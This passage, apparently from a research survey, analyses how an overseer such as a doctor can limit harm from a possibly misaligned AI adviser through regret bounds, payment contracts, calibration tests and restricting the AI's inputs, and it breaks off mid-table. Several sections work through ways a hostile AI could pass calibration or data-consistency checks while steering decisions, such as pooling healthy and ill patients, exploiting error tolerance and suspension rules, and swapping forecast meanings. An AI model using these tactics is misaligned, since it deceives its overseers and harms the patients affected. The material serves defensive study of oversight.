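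This safety makes the overseer slower to benefit from a good AI. For T = 10,000 rounds, Sani and colleagues' formula sets η to about 0.015, and the extra regret relative to the AI can be as much as 2√(T ln T), or about 607. The table compares the two methods for a doctor who has 10,000 patients, 40% of whom need treatment, and whose default is to treat nobody.

| | Exponential weights | (A,B)-Prod |
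|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed limit on loss relative to the default | 59 | 1.4 |
| Guaranteed limit on loss relative to the AI | 59 | 607 |
| Expected loss if the AI recommends only needless treatments | 30 | 1 |
| Expected gain missed if the AI is always right | 30 | 278 |

If the AI were perfect, a doctor using (A,B)-Prod would see about 700 patients before following the AI even half the time. Over all 10,000 patients, the doctor would still collect about 3,700 of the 4,000 units available.

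The default in (A,B)-Prod can be any strategy, including one that learns, so a hospital could keep improving its own protocol and have the same guarantee relative to the improved version. But the overseer has to decide in advance which adviser to protect, which is easy if they already trust the default. *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) shows that if the overseer protects the wrong one, the regret can be of order √T even when the other adviser would have allowed much less.

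Even-Dar and colleagues' other algorithm, Phased Aggression, raises the stakes only after winning. It can use any learning algorithm whose regret is at most R. At first the overseer gives the learning algorithm 1/R of the influence and the default the rest, so the overseer can fall at most 1 behind the default. Once the better adviser has beaten the default by 2R, the overseer has gained at least 1. The learning algorithm then restarts with twice the influence, which puts up to 2 at risk. The next phase risks up to 4, but by then the overseer has gained at least 3. Whenever the process stops, the overseer is at most 1 behind the default. With R = 59, the regret to the better adviser is at most about 810.

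Some such trade-off is unavoidable. Even-Dar and colleagues proved that any algorithm whose regret to the best adviser is of order √T can also lose order √T to the default. In *Prediction strategies without loss*, Kapralov and Panigrahy (2010) found the best possible trade-off, up to constant factors. The loss to the default can shrink towards zero as T grows if the overseer accepts a regret of order √(T log T) to the better adviser.

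But the constants in their theorem are large. In their simplest problem, a gambler bets up to 1 on each of a series of bits. With 10,000 bits, one setting of the algorithm guarantees a total loss below 0.025, but the gambler may win 4,200 less than someone who always bet on the more common bit. With a million bits, this possible shortfall drops from 42% to about 4% of the total stakes, while the limit on the loss rises to 0.25.

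These guarantees apply to the AI's recommendations regardless of its goals. But they give the AI no incentive to share its information. If an informed AI gives useless advice, the overseer gets roughly the default payoff.

An AI can also build up a lead and then destroy it. Suppose a perfect AI advises the doctor on 10,000 patients and then starts recommending only needless treatments. Under (A,B)-Prod, its weight would by then be so large that the doctor would treat nearly 3,700 healthy people. The guarantee still holds, because the doctor is no worse off in total than without the AI, but that does not help the patients who were treated needlessly.

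### Hiring the AI on a contract

Olszewski and Peski's contracts also give the AI a reason to be useful. The overseer offers a list of contracts that differ only in the length of a grace period, and the AI chooses one or declines them all. Under each contract, the AI gives a forecast in every period and the overseer takes the action that is best according to that forecast. The overseer cannot dismiss the AI during the grace period, but afterwards dismisses it for good as soon as the average gain over the default from following its advice is no higher than its basic fee.

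The fee, w, compensates the AI for what it could have earned elsewhere. If its advice earns u in a given period, the AI receives

w + θ(u − w)

where θ is a small share of the surplus. For example, suppose the fee is 0.05 per patient and θ is 1%. A perfect AI that earns the doctor 0.4 per patient then receives 0.0535 on average and leaves the doctor with about 0.347.

Without a grace period, one unlucky outcome at the start could get an informed AI dismissed. The overseer doesn't know how long the grace period should be, because the true process might make good advice look bad for the first thousand periods or the first million. An AI that knows the process can work out how long it needs. Olszewski and Peski credit Eran Shmaya with pointing out that this requires the expert to know something about the distant future as well as the next outcome.

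The contracts' epsilon-safety is simple to explain when the overseer cares only about the long-run average payoff. If the overseer dismisses the AI, the default payoff applies in every later period, so the average approaches it. If the overseer never dismisses the AI, the average payoff from the AI's advice has stayed above the fee, and the overseer keeps all but θ of the surplus. Neither case depends on whether the AI is honest or wants to be paid.

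The other aim is for the overseer to earn nearly as much as an honest expert would provide, and this does depend on the AI wanting to be paid. The AI's long-run average income is w plus θ/(1 − θ) times the overseer's average gain, so an AI that wants more income does best by maximising that gain.

Because long-run averages ignore any finite harm, a hostile AI could choose a grace period of a billion patients and the contract would still count as perfectly safe. Every grace period on the list is finite, but they can be arbitrarily long, so the total harm has no upper limit. A hospital could cap the grace period at 1,000 patients, which would limit the loss to about 1,000 plus fees, but it would then dismiss some informed AIs too early.

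Olszewski and Peski also describe an alternative based on Hannan's theorem. The expert makes a recommendation in every period and receives the fee only when the overseer uses it. In the long run, the overseer does at least as well as the better of always using the default and always following the expert, without anyone having to choose a grace period. This arrangement burdens a human expert, who has to prepare forecasts without knowing whether they will be paid for. It seems better suited to an AI whose forecasts cost very little to produce, especially as (A,B)-Prod could limit the total loss.

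### When the future counts for less

If the overseer discounts the future at a fixed rate, each decision has a positive weight in the total, so early mistakes now affect it. Olszewski and Peski prove that, under mild conditions, no list of contracts can then meet both aims for every epsilon.

The doctor's problem shows why, even with a single patient and no fee. Suppose an AI knows that the probability of need is 0.8. If the doctor treats a patient who turns out to be healthy, the loss is 1, so a safe contract must make the AI pay back about 1. The AI expects to make this payment 20% of the time, so it will accept only if it receives at least 0.25 when the patient does need treatment. But an AI that is certain the patient needs treatment can accept the same contract, forecast 0.8, and collect 0.25 without risk. The doctor is left with 0.75 instead of the 1 that an honest AI would have provided.

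Whether the problem disappears as the discount factor approaches 1 depends on whether the overseer can let the expert go and later rehire them. Olszewski and Peski illustrate this with a two-period example in which the state in each period is 1 or −1. The overseer earns 6 by betting on the correct state, loses 12 by betting on the wrong one, and earns nothing by not betting. The expert can earn 1 per period elsewhere.

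Suppose first that the overseer cannot rehire. One expert, Ann, knows that the first state is a fair coin toss between 1 and −1. She also knows that the second state will be 1 if the first is 1, and another fair toss if the first is −1. Her knowledge is useless in the first period but may be worth 6 in the second. The overseer has to employ her from the start to use her in the second period, which is worthwhile at her normal fee of 1 per period.

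If the first state is −1, the overseer gains nothing from Ann and lets her go. A safe contract therefore cannot pay her more than a tiny amount in that case, leaving her with only the 1 she earns elsewhere in the second period. She could have earned 2 by refusing the job. To make accepting worthwhile, the overseer must pay her 3 if the first state is 1, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2.

A second expert, Bob, knows that both states will be 1. If he reported this honestly for the normal fee, the overseer would make 12 − 2 = 10. But he can accept Ann's contract, repeat her forecasts, and collect 3 for certain. The overseer then doesn't bet in the first period and makes only 6 − 3 = 3. Any other contract would also have to pay Bob at least 3 to attract him.

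If the overseer can hire at will, Ann can work elsewhere in the first period and start only if the first state is 1. She no longer risks a period of unpaid work, so she doesn't need the high payment that attracted Bob. The contract isn't safe over just two periods, because an uninformed expert's wrong forecast in the second could still cause a loss of 12. Olszewski and Peski prove that with enough patience, and the freedom to stop and restart, the overseer can achieve both aims as closely as desired, but that without rehiring this is generally impossible, even in the limit.

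In the proof, the overseer reviews the expert's performance at regular intervals and permanently dismisses any expert who loses too much in one interval. Between reviews, the expert chooses when to give advice. The intervals must be long enough for an informed expert's luck to even out, but short enough that one bad interval has little effect on the total.

These requirements demand an overseer who gives great weight to the distant future. With a fee of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1 per patient (a quarter of what a perfect AI is worth), the formulas in the proof require reviews to be at least 270,000 patients apart. The doctor would need an effective horizon of more than 8 million patients. The proof isn't optimized to keep these numbers small, but with numbers this large, the theorem gives an ordinary hospital little assurance.

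### Paying for a single forecast

A payment scheme can need much less data if the overseer can rely on how the AI responds to money. *At Least Do No Harm* (Sandroni, 2014) shows that one observed outcome is enough. Joshua Teitelbaum's review in Jotwell gives the example of a company that asks an expert how likely the tax authority is to disallow a deduction. The contract pays the expert a fixed fee plus the squared-error difference described in the previous section.

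If the true probability is q, the default is d and the forecast is f, the expected value of the variable part is

(q − d)² − (q − f)²

An informed expert maximises this by reporting q. An uninformed expert who judges each option by its worst case will repeat d, because any other forecast has a negative expected payment if d is right.

All of this depends on that last assumption. Teitelbaum calls it equivalent to extreme risk aversion, but finds it reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the true odds. An AI might prefer to act on a guess. Suppose the default is 40% and an AI with no information about the patient guesses 50%. It expects to earn 0.01 by reporting that guess. The doctor then treats the patient, and if the default was right, the doctor's expected loss is 0.2 while the AI's is 0.01. Raising the stakes doesn't help, because the AI still expects to profit from its guess.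 Sandroni's scheme works even if the overseer doesn't know the expert's attitude to risk, but an expert who trusts a guess can still do harm.

Barreras and Riascos extend the scheme to two experts so that uninformed ones refuse the contract. Each expert receives a small bonus plus an amount, possibly negative, that depends on how much more accurate their forecast was than the other's. An uninformed expert has to consider that the rival may know the truth, in which case the uninformed expert's expected payment is negative. The scheme fails if both can be sure of making the same forecast, as two copies of one AI might, because each then collects the bonus.

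None of these payments protects an overseer from an AI that doesn't care about money.

### Limiting what the AI can destroy

An AI may also be unable to pay penalties. *Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (Chassang 2011, final version 2013) studies an agent who invests for someone else and can never owe money. Ideally, the agent would receive a fixed share α of all gains relative to the default and pay the same share of all losses. Chassang proves that this contract offers the best possible guarantee when the agent is risk-neutral and must spend money to gather information. If gathering information costs at most 4% of the returns under the ideal arrangement, a 20% share secures at least two thirds of the greatest possible surplus.

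Since the agent cannot pay for losses, Chassang's *calibrated contract* imitates this arrangement by also adjusting how many decisions the agent controls. The overseer keeps track of two quantities:

- *Excess pay* is what the agent has received so far minus α times the actual gain.
- *Missed gain* is the most the overseer has lost, over any stretch of time up to the present, by not following the agent fully.

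The agent's share of the next decisions is

α × missed gain/(excess pay + α × missed gain)

with negative quantities counted as zero. If both are zero, the agent controls everything. For example, suppose α is 20%, the agent has received 4, and the actual gain is 10. The agent should have received 2, so the excess pay is 2. If the missed gain is 15, the agent controls 3/(2 + 3), or 60%, of the next decisions. While there is excess pay, the agent receives nothing more.

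Chassang proves that if each decision can gain or lose at most 1 relative to the default, then after T decisions the missed gain is at most √T and the excess pay is at most α√T. Both limits hold for every sequence of outcomes, however the agent behaves. Because total pay is never negative, the overseer is never more than √T behind the default after paying the agent. For 10,000 patients, this limit is 100, compared with 1.4 for (A,B)-Prod before any fees.

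In return, the doctor gets much better protection against an AI that turns hostile after a good start. The AI's total pay never falls, and the contract never lets it lag more than α behind the AI's share of the gains. If the gains later disappear, the AI has already been paid more than its share, and it loses control. Together, these two limits mean that the overseer's gain can never fall more than √T + 1 below its previous peak. Under (A,B)-Prod, the AI that was perfect for 10,000 patients and then turned hostile could destroy nearly all of the 3,700 units the doctor had gained. Under a calibrated contract, the doctor would have gained about 4,000 units, before the AI's share, and could lose at most about 142 of them over the next 10,000 patients.

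Chassang's theorem about the overseer's profits requires an agent who tries to maximise its pay. With such an agent, the calibrated contract performs almost as well over a long period as one that also makes the agent share losses, although the overseer must give up a slightly larger share of the gains. *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material* (2013) extends the analysis to discounting and to agents who are not fully rational.

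The limits on the loss hold even if no money changes hands. An overseer could calculate and record the payments without making them, and use the record only to set how many decisions the AI gets. An AI motivated by the money would then have no reason to try hard, but one that never wanted it could do no more harm than before.

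## What can an AI with its own aims gain while staying calibrated?

Passing a calibration test doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, but calibrated forecasts do protect an overseer who acts on them. In the long run, an overseer who takes the best response to every forecast does at least as well as they would have by always taking the same action, whichever action that was. This holds regardless of who made the forecasts or why. However, an AI that knows the truth can stay calibrated while keeping all the benefit of its knowledge for itself.

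### Why calibrated forecasts are safe to act on

If the AI's forecasts are calibrated, a fraction p of the patients given a forecast of p needed treatment. Treating these patients would have earned 2p − 1 per patient on average, as the forecast implied, and not treating them would have earned 0. The doctor chose whichever was higher for each value of p, so no fixed action would have done better overall.

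The argument applies to any decision, because an action's average payoff within a group depends only on how often each outcome occurred there. Jain and Perchet (2026) prove the long-run version in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*. The overseer earns what the forecasts led them to expect, and no other way of turning the forecasts into actions would have earned more. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls these two parts of the guarantee "no surprises" and "no regrets".

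Real records have some calibration error, K. Suppose the doctor treats a group with a forecast of p, but only a fraction f, less than half, needed treatment. The loss per patient is 1 − 2f, which is at most 2(p − f) because p is at least one half. The same kind of bound holds for a group that the doctor wrongly leaves untreated, so the average loss over all patients is at most 2K. An uninformed forecaster can keep the expected calibration error over 10,000 patients below 1/21, which limits the doctor's expected total loss to about 950. This guarantee is much weaker than the bound of 59 that exponential weights provides.

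Calibrated forecasts can serve many overseers at once. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example that assigns a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and a loss of 0.9 to being caught in the rain without one, so it is worth carrying one whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone planning an outdoor party would use a different threshold. Both can rely on the same forecasts, and the forecaster doesn't need to know either threshold.

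### Calibrating only for the decision at hand

A doctor choosing between two options doesn't need full calibration, which can be very hard to check. Suppose a forecast gives the probabilities of seven skin diseases, each rounded to the nearest 10%. There are 8,008 possible forecasts, and a full check would need enough patients for each forecast the AI uses.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposed *decision calibration*, which considers only differences between forecasts that could change a decision. Later work uses a slightly stronger version that is easier to state. For each action, the average forecast must match the actual frequencies across all the cases in which the forecast makes that action the best response. In the treatment example, this requires only two comparisons, one for patients with forecasts of at least 50% and one for the rest. The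 data needed for Zhao and colleagues' method of correcting a model's forecasts grows polynomially with the number of diseases and actions, whereas the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of diseases. Their method also improved decisions in tests on images of skin lesions.

A decision-calibrated forecaster can be wrong about every patient. Suppose the AI forecasts 60% for half of the patients and 80% for the other half, when the true figures are 40% and 100%. The doctor treats everyone, and the forecasts and the true figures both average 70%, so the forecasts are decision calibrated. The doctor earns 0.4 per patient, as the forecasts implied, and would have earned 0 by treating nobody. But treating only the patients with a forecast of 80% would have earned 0.5, so the guarantee is weaker than the one from full calibration. It ensures only that the doctor couldn't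 have gained by replacing one action with another wherever it was used. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when decision calibration is only approximate, the possible gain from such replacements is at most proportional to the calibration error.

The doctor would need further evidence before treating only the patients with a forecast of 80%, because the true figures could just as well have been 100% for the first half and 40% for the second. Treating only the second half would then have lost 0.1 per patient. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies an overseer in this position, who knows that the forecasts meet some condition weaker than full calibration. The paper's cautious policy is to find the worst case that the condition allows for each decision rule, and choose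 the rule with the highest expected payoff in its worst case.

Under decision calibration, the cautious policy, meaning the one with the best worst case, is provably to take the best response to each forecast. Best response earns the same amount under every truth that decision calibration allows, because decision calibration fixes the average need among the cases that get each action. One of those truths is that every forecast is exactly right, and in that case no rule earns more than best response. So no other rule can have a better worst case. Further calibration conditions don't change this conclusion, and one set of forecasts can meet the conditions for several overseers with different payoffs.

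Under weaker conditions, the cautious policy can depart from the forecasts:

- If the doctor has no guarantee at all, the cautious policy is to treat nobody.
- If only the overall average is right, the doctor should ignore the individual forecasts and act on the average.
- If the average is right within each of several ranges of forecasts, the doctor should act on the average for the range. Suppose the range from 40% to 60% contains equal numbers of patients at 42% and 56%. The average is 49%, so the doctor treats none of them.

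Kiyani and colleagues compared a cautious policy with best response, using a model that predicts demand for rental bikes. They assumed only that the model's errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts, which standard training roughly ensures. On ordinary test data, the cautious policy scored lower than best response, 0.463 to 0.474. When they changed the outcomes to hurt best response as much as the assumption allowed, the cautious policy scored higher, 0.412 to 0.393.

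An overseer may also want to know how much they are losing by trusting the forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues show that an overseer cannot measure this from any finite record if the comparison includes every possible way of reinterpreting the forecasts. When no two forecasts are the same, some reinterpretation will always fit the record perfectly by luck. A finite record can be enough if the comparison includes only reinterpretations that never give a higher forecast a lower value than a lower forecast. For the doctor, this means asking whether a different treatment threshold would have done better.

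### Blurring the truth without biasing it

An informed AI can choose between different forecasts and still be calibrated. Jain and Perchet illustrate this with weather that has an 80% chance of staying the same from one day to the next. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who only says 60% or 40% can also be calibrated, by using each forecast after a mix of rainy and dry days. If two thirds of the 60% forecasts follow rainy days and one third follow dry days, the average chance of rain is 60%. But a forecaster who keeps saying 100% can't stay calibrated, because the chance of rain is never above 80%.

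A calibrated AI can pool cases with different true probabilities and announce the average for the pool. Jain and Perchet prove that it can't announce anything else in the long run, provided that the process is *stationary* and *ergodic*, which roughly means that its statistics don't change over time and that one long record is enough to learn them. Formally, the distribution of forecasts must be a *mean-preserving contraction* of the distribution of true probabilities.

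Now suppose that 30% of patients need treatment, the AI knows which ones, and it wants the doctor to treat as many people as possible. It can make these forecasts:

| Patients | Share | AI's forecast | Doctor's action | Contribution to payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need treatment | 30% | 50% | treat | +0.3 |
| Healthy, chosen at random | 30% | 50% | treat | −0.3 |
| Other healthy patients | 40% | 0% | do not treat | 0 |

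Half of the patients with a forecast of 50% need treatment, and none of those with a forecast of 0% do, so the AI passes the calibration test. The doctor treats 60% of patients and earns 0, the same as if they treated nobody. Truthful forecasts would have earned 0.3. The no-regret guarantee holds, but the doctor gains nothing from an AI that could have forecast every patient's need correctly.

The AI can get at most 60% of patients treated, because at least half of those treated must need treatment and only 30% of all patients do. The convention that the doctor treats at a forecast of exactly 50% makes little difference. If the AI had to forecast 51%, it could still get 58.8% of patients treated, and the doctor would earn about 0.012 per patient. An AI that wanted as few treatments as possible could forecast 30% for everyone, and the doctor would again earn 0.

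Economists already knew the 60% figure from *Bayesian persuasion*, a problem that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will say in each circumstance. The receiver knows the rule and the underlying frequencies, and draws the correct conclusion from each message. When two different true probabilities are possible, a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief shows the best result the sender can get. In the treatment example, the AI's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 50% and 1 for beliefs at 50% or above. By mixing messages, the AI can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph. The line from the point at 0% to the point at 50% has a height of 0.6 at 30%, which gives the 60% figure.

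Jain and Perchet's main theorem is that an informed sender who faces a calibration test gets exactly the persuasion payoff, even though the sender makes no commitment and the receiver knows neither the frequencies nor the sender's rule. The test replaces the commitment because it requires the sender to keep the meanings of its words consistent with the record.

How much the overseer loses depends on the AI's aims. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform whose users spend more time on it when its forecasts are vague, but which gains reputation from precise ones. The true chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. For some weights on the two aims, the platform does best to announce 15% and 85% instead, and it keeps these forecasts calibrated by swapping them in one case out of nine. A user who follows the forecasts is then right 85% of the time instead of 95%.

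Persuasion can also be benign. Tang and colleagues mention a utility company that forecasts stress on the grid to encourage people to save energy. Their algorithm uses a limited sample to find forecasts that are nearly the best for the sender, so the sender doesn't need to know the true distribution exactly. They also prove that any decision-calibrated forecaster can be turned into a fully calibrated one that gives the sender the same payoff, so an overseer doesn't limit persuasion by demanding full calibration instead of decision calibration.

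### What an uninformed AI can gain

An uninformed AI can also stay calibrated, but Jain and Perchet show that its guaranteed payoff is lower than an informed AI's. Suppose an adversary chooses which patients need treatment, and 60% of them do overall. The adversary can arrange the patients in blocks so that just under half need treatment in the blocks containing 80% of the patients, and everyone needs it in the remaining blocks. An uninformed AI that stays calibrated may then get only about 20% of patients treated. If need instead follows a Markov process, the AI can learn the overall frequency, forecast about a 60% chance of need for every patient, and get them all treated.

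When only 30% need treatment, the guarantee is zero in both cases, compared with 60% of patients for an informed AI. An AI can therefore be credible without information, but information makes it better at persuasion. This is a problem for an overseer, because the AI that could teach the doctor the most can also gain the most by reporting what it knows imprecisely.

### Tolerance, suspension and learning

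Any practical calibration test has to tolerate some error, which an AI can use to its advantage. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) derives the best forecasts for a sender, here the AI, that is allowed a fixed amount of calibration error. If the sender cares only about how the receiver responds, its best forecasts are too high at the high end, too low at the low end, and calibrated in between. If no error is allowed, the problem is ordinary Bayesian persuasion.

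With an allowance of 5 percentage points, the AI in the treatment example can give 70% of patients a forecast of 50%, though only three in seven of them need treatment. The doctor then earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 per patient, a loss equal to the limit of 2K. Even with an allowance of 3 points, which a truthful forecaster may need, the doctor could lose 600 over 10,000 patients. Feng and Tang note that neural networks trained for accuracy often show the same pattern of exaggeration at both ends, so the pattern alone is not evidence of an ulterior motive.

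What happens after a failed test matters as well. In Jain and Perchet's model, the sender pays a cost in every period in which its past record fails, and they assume that this cost is large compared with what the sender has at stake. Without that assumption, a sender might gain by failing now and then. The following example, which is not theirs, shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the doctor goes back to treating nobody whenever the AI's record is outside the tolerance, and trusts the AI again as soon as the record recovers. A hostile AI first uses up the tolerance. It then does the following:

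- While the doctor trusts it, it forecasts 50% for the next healthy patient. The doctor treats that patient, and the record fails.
- While the doctor ignores it, it forecasts 50% for the next patient who needs treatment. The doctor does not treat that patient, and the record recovers.
- It forecasts truthfully for everyone else.

Half of the patients with a forecast of 50% need treatment, so the record stays calibrated in the long run. But the doctor acts on that forecast only for the healthy patients. If 30% of all patients need treatment, the doctor trusts the AI for 30% of patients and loses an average of 0.4 on each of them, or 0.12 per patient overall. The no-regret proof doesn't apply, because it assumes that the doctor acts on every forecast. Dismissing the AI permanently would stop this scheme, but it would risk losing a truthful AI that had bad luck.

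An overseer could drop the calibration test and learn from payoffs how to respond to each forecast. Jain and Perchet show that this doesn't prevent persuasion either. They consider *mean-based* learners, such as the exponential-weights algorithm, which mostly choose whichever response has earned the most so far. Against such a learner, an informed sender can always get at least the persuasion payoff, and sometimes more.

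In the paper's example, the true chance of an event is 20% on half of the days and 80% on the others, and the overseer has four actions. The sender says "low" and "high" truthfully for the first half of the game, then swaps the two words. By then the overseer has so much evidence for the old meanings that they keep acting on them for a while, before settling on compromise actions that the sender prefers. The sender earns about 2.55 per period, more than the persuasion payoff of 2. The example's payoffs imply that the overseer earns 5 per period, compared with 6.4 if the forecasts were truthful throughout. The overseer has no regret, because the best fixed action would also have earned 5, but they gain nothing from the sender's knowledge.

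### When the overseer knows something the AI does not

So far the default has been a fixed action. A doctor who examines patients has a better default, and following a calibrated AI can do worse than that default. Suppose half of all patients need treatment and the doctor can tell which. Treating only those patients earns an average of 0.5 across all patients. An AI that forecasts 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who follows it treats everyone and earns an average of 0.

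The AI in this example needn't be hostile. It might honestly report the best forecast its data allow. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a calibrated probability is a safe guide only for someone who has no relevant information beyond the model's. According to them, the largest possible loss occurs in cases like this one, where the person's own information reveals the answer and the model's input is useless. Organisations often keep a person in charge because they expect that person to notice things the model can't.

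It might seem that a sensible doctor could just combine the two opinions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this can fail even with perfectly calibrated forecasts. They assume that a rational doctor who would treat a patient at given levels of confidence would also treat at higher levels. In some cases, every such rule is worse than the best one. Here is an example with four equally large groups of patients:

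| Doctor's own view | AI's forecast | Share who need treatment | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 40% | 10% | do not treat |
| Doubtful | 60% | 75% | treat |
| Confident | 40% | 70% | treat |
| Confident | 60% | 45% | do not treat |

The AI is calibrated, since the averages for its two forecasts are 40% and 60%. The doctor's confidence is also informative. But when the forecast and the doctor's confidence both favour treatment, the doctor should not treat, perhaps because a different illness produces both signs. The best rule earns 0.225 per patient. Treating whenever either one favours it earns 0.2, the most that any rule of the kind a rational doctor would use can earn.

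The overseer can fix this by requiring the AI to be calibrated separately for each thing the overseer might know, which is a form of *multicalibration*. In the table, the AI would have to forecast 10%, 75%, 70% and 45% for the four groups. In the earlier example, it would have to forecast 100% for the patients the doctor believes are ill and 0% for the others. The no-regret proof then applies within each group, so the doctor does at least as well as any default that assigns one action to each of the doctor's own signals. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that multicalibration with respect to the doctor's own confidence is enough to make a sensible rule optimal. Their experiments on four tasks with real human experts suggest that it may lead to better decisions.

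For this to work, the doctor has to record an opinion before seeing the forecast, and the AI generally needs to know that opinion, though a single number may be enough. Hullman and colleagues note that the information behind an expert's opinion, such as a patient's manner, is often hard to write down, and suggest calibrating to the expert's prediction instead. Multicalibration also doesn't prevent persuasion. An AI that aims for many treatments can still pool healthy and ill patients within each group, and leave the doctor no better off than the default would have.

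The stronger condition needs more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) considers a learner that must produce forecasts with an error of at most ε from a random sample of cases. For ordinary calibration, about 1/ε² cases are enough, because the learner can estimate the overall average and always forecast that. With a small, fixed number of yes-or-no signals, the learner can do the same for each combination of signal values. Three signals give eight combinations, which need up to eight times as much data. This becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. A different method needs only about 1/ε³ cases, and the paper proves that no method can do substantially better in general.

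| Permitted error | Ordinary calibration | Three yes-or-no signals | Many groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 400 | 3,200 | 8,000 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 80,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they show how the requirements grow, not how many patients a hospital would need. The error measure weights each group by its size. If a signal applies to only 1% of patients, the AI can be completely wrong about all of them and still have an error of at most 1 point for that group. A doctor whose private knowledge matters mainly for rare cases would need a much stricter error limit and far more data to enforce it.

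## How much harm can a model do if it only has to agree with known data?

Calibration tests and learning rules need a series of outcomes, but an overseer may have to accept or refuse a model before seeing any. Suppose a hospital has reliable records of how many patients need a treatment. An AI makes one report on how another attribute, such as a heartbeat pattern the hospital has never studied, relates to that need. The hospital can only check whether the report agrees with its records. Fudenberg and Liang work out how much harm a report can do if it passes this check.

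### What the records leave open

The hospital knows what share of its patients has the attribute, and the share in the AI's report must match it. Its records also show how common need is in each group they distinguish, such as an age bracket. Within each group, the levels of need that the AI reports must average to the recorded figure. A model that meets both conditions is *admissible*.

Statisticians knew about the gap in this check before anyone applied it to AI. *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment* (Manski, 2018) studies clinicians who have a trustworthy risk figure based on some of a patient's attributes and want to take more attributes into account. The known figures narrow the range of possible risks but don't determine the exact risk. For example, if 40% of patients need treatment and 40% have the new attribute, the two groups could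 be identical or have nobody in common. The share who need treatment could therefore be anything from 0 to 100% among patients with the attribute, and anything from 0 to two thirds among the other 60% of patients.

The records limit the possible rate of need much more tightly for a large group. If 25% of patients need treatment and only 1% have the attribute, the rate among the other 99% must be between 24.2% and 25.3%.

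### The best case and the worst case

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI knows the true relationship between the attribute and need. An aligned AI reports it, and a misaligned one reports whichever admissible model will hurt the overseer most. The overseer cannot tell which kind of AI it has and takes the best response to the report. The *best-case payoff* is what the overseer gets with an aligned AI and the most favourable true relationship that the records allow, and the *worst-case payoff* is what it gets with a misaligned AI and the least favourable one.

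In the main example, 40% of patients need treatment and 40% have the attribute. With the usual payoffs, the default is to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. Suppose that everyone with the attribute needs treatment and nobody else does. If an aligned AI reports this, the doctor treats exactly the right people, for a payoff of 0.4. A misaligned AI can report the following instead.

| Patients | Share | True need | Reported need | Doctor's action | Contribution to payoff |
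|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the attribute | 40% | 100% | 0% | do not treat | 0 |
| Without the attribute | 60% | 0% | 66.7% | treat | −0.6 |

This report passes the check because the shares are correct and the average reported need, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, matches the recorded figure. The doctor treats every healthy patient and nobody who is ill. No report could do more damage, because only 60% of patients are healthy.

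An AI that cared only about earning a fee for each treatment would also send this report, even without malice. It could not get everyone treated, because that would require a reported need of at least 50% in both groups. The next largest share it could get treated is 60%.

If the doctor saw each patient's result before treating the next, the rules for repeated decisions would soon stop the treatments. But a national guideline might reach thousands of patients before any results came in.

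### Giving the AI less to see

The overseer can't verify the report but can choose which attributes the AI receives. In the earlier population, 25% of patients need treatment. Suppose the AI receives an attribute that only 1% of patients have. No admissible report can put need among the other 99% above 25.3%, so the doctor will not treat them whatever the AI reports. The report can change the doctor's decision only for the 1%, which limits both the possible loss and the possible gain to 0.01 per patient, averaged over the whole population.

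More generally, let p be the share of patients who need treatment. To get a share s of the population treated, the AI has to report that at least half of those people need it. That is at least s/2 of the population, which can't exceed p, so s can be at most 2p. When p is 25%, the AI can get up to half of all patients treated, if its data let it pick out a suitable half. A hospital that gives the AI complete patient records may lose 0.5 per patient, while a perfect AI would gain it only 0.25. If the AI instead gets a single attribute that isolates 25% of patients, the best case is still 0.25 but the worst case improves to −0.25, because the AI can't report that half of the remaining 75% need treatment when only 25% of all patients do.

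Fudenberg and Liang prove that the same is true of any rich set of attributes. Some attribute with only two values does as well as the whole set in the best case and no worse in the worst case. Both cases depend on how many people the AI can separate from the rest. If 30% of patients need treatment and a hospital will accept mistreating at most 10%, it can let the AI see one cluster of 10% or several smaller clusters that add up to 10%, as long as it pools everyone else.

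This limit on harm is more dependable than the possible gain. The best case assumes that the isolated patients happen to need treatment, and an attribute chosen only for its rarity will usually be irrelevant to whether they do.

### The frontier between gain and harm

Each choice of attribute gives a pair of payoffs, one for the worst case and one for the best. The *efficient frontier* is the set of pairs where the overseer cannot raise one payoff without lowering the other, including pairs reached by choosing between attributes at random.

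If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, an attribute that isolates a share q, up to p, gives the pair (−q, q). The frontier is then a straight line, along which each unit of possible gain comes with one unit of possible harm. The line runs from the *distrust point*, (0, 0), where the AI receives no attribute and the doctor follows the default, to the *trust point*, (−p, p), where the attribute is just common enough to identify everyone who needs treatment.

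Now let the overseer give the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α, where α could be the probability that the AI is misaligned. The value of isolating a share q is

−αq + (1 − α)q = (1 − 2α)q

so the overseer should go all the way to the trust point if α is below one half, and all the way to the distrust point if it is above. An attribute that isolates only 1% of patients makes sense for an overseer with a fixed limit on acceptable harm, but not for one who simply weighs harm against gain.

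### Why groups near 50% are different

When between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment, a misaligned AI can choose which of the two groups to have treated, those who need it or those who don't. This is what went wrong in the 40/60 example. The table shows the options when 40% need treatment.

| Share the attribute isolates | Share treated in the worst case | Worst-case payoff | Best-case payoff |
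|---|---|---|---|
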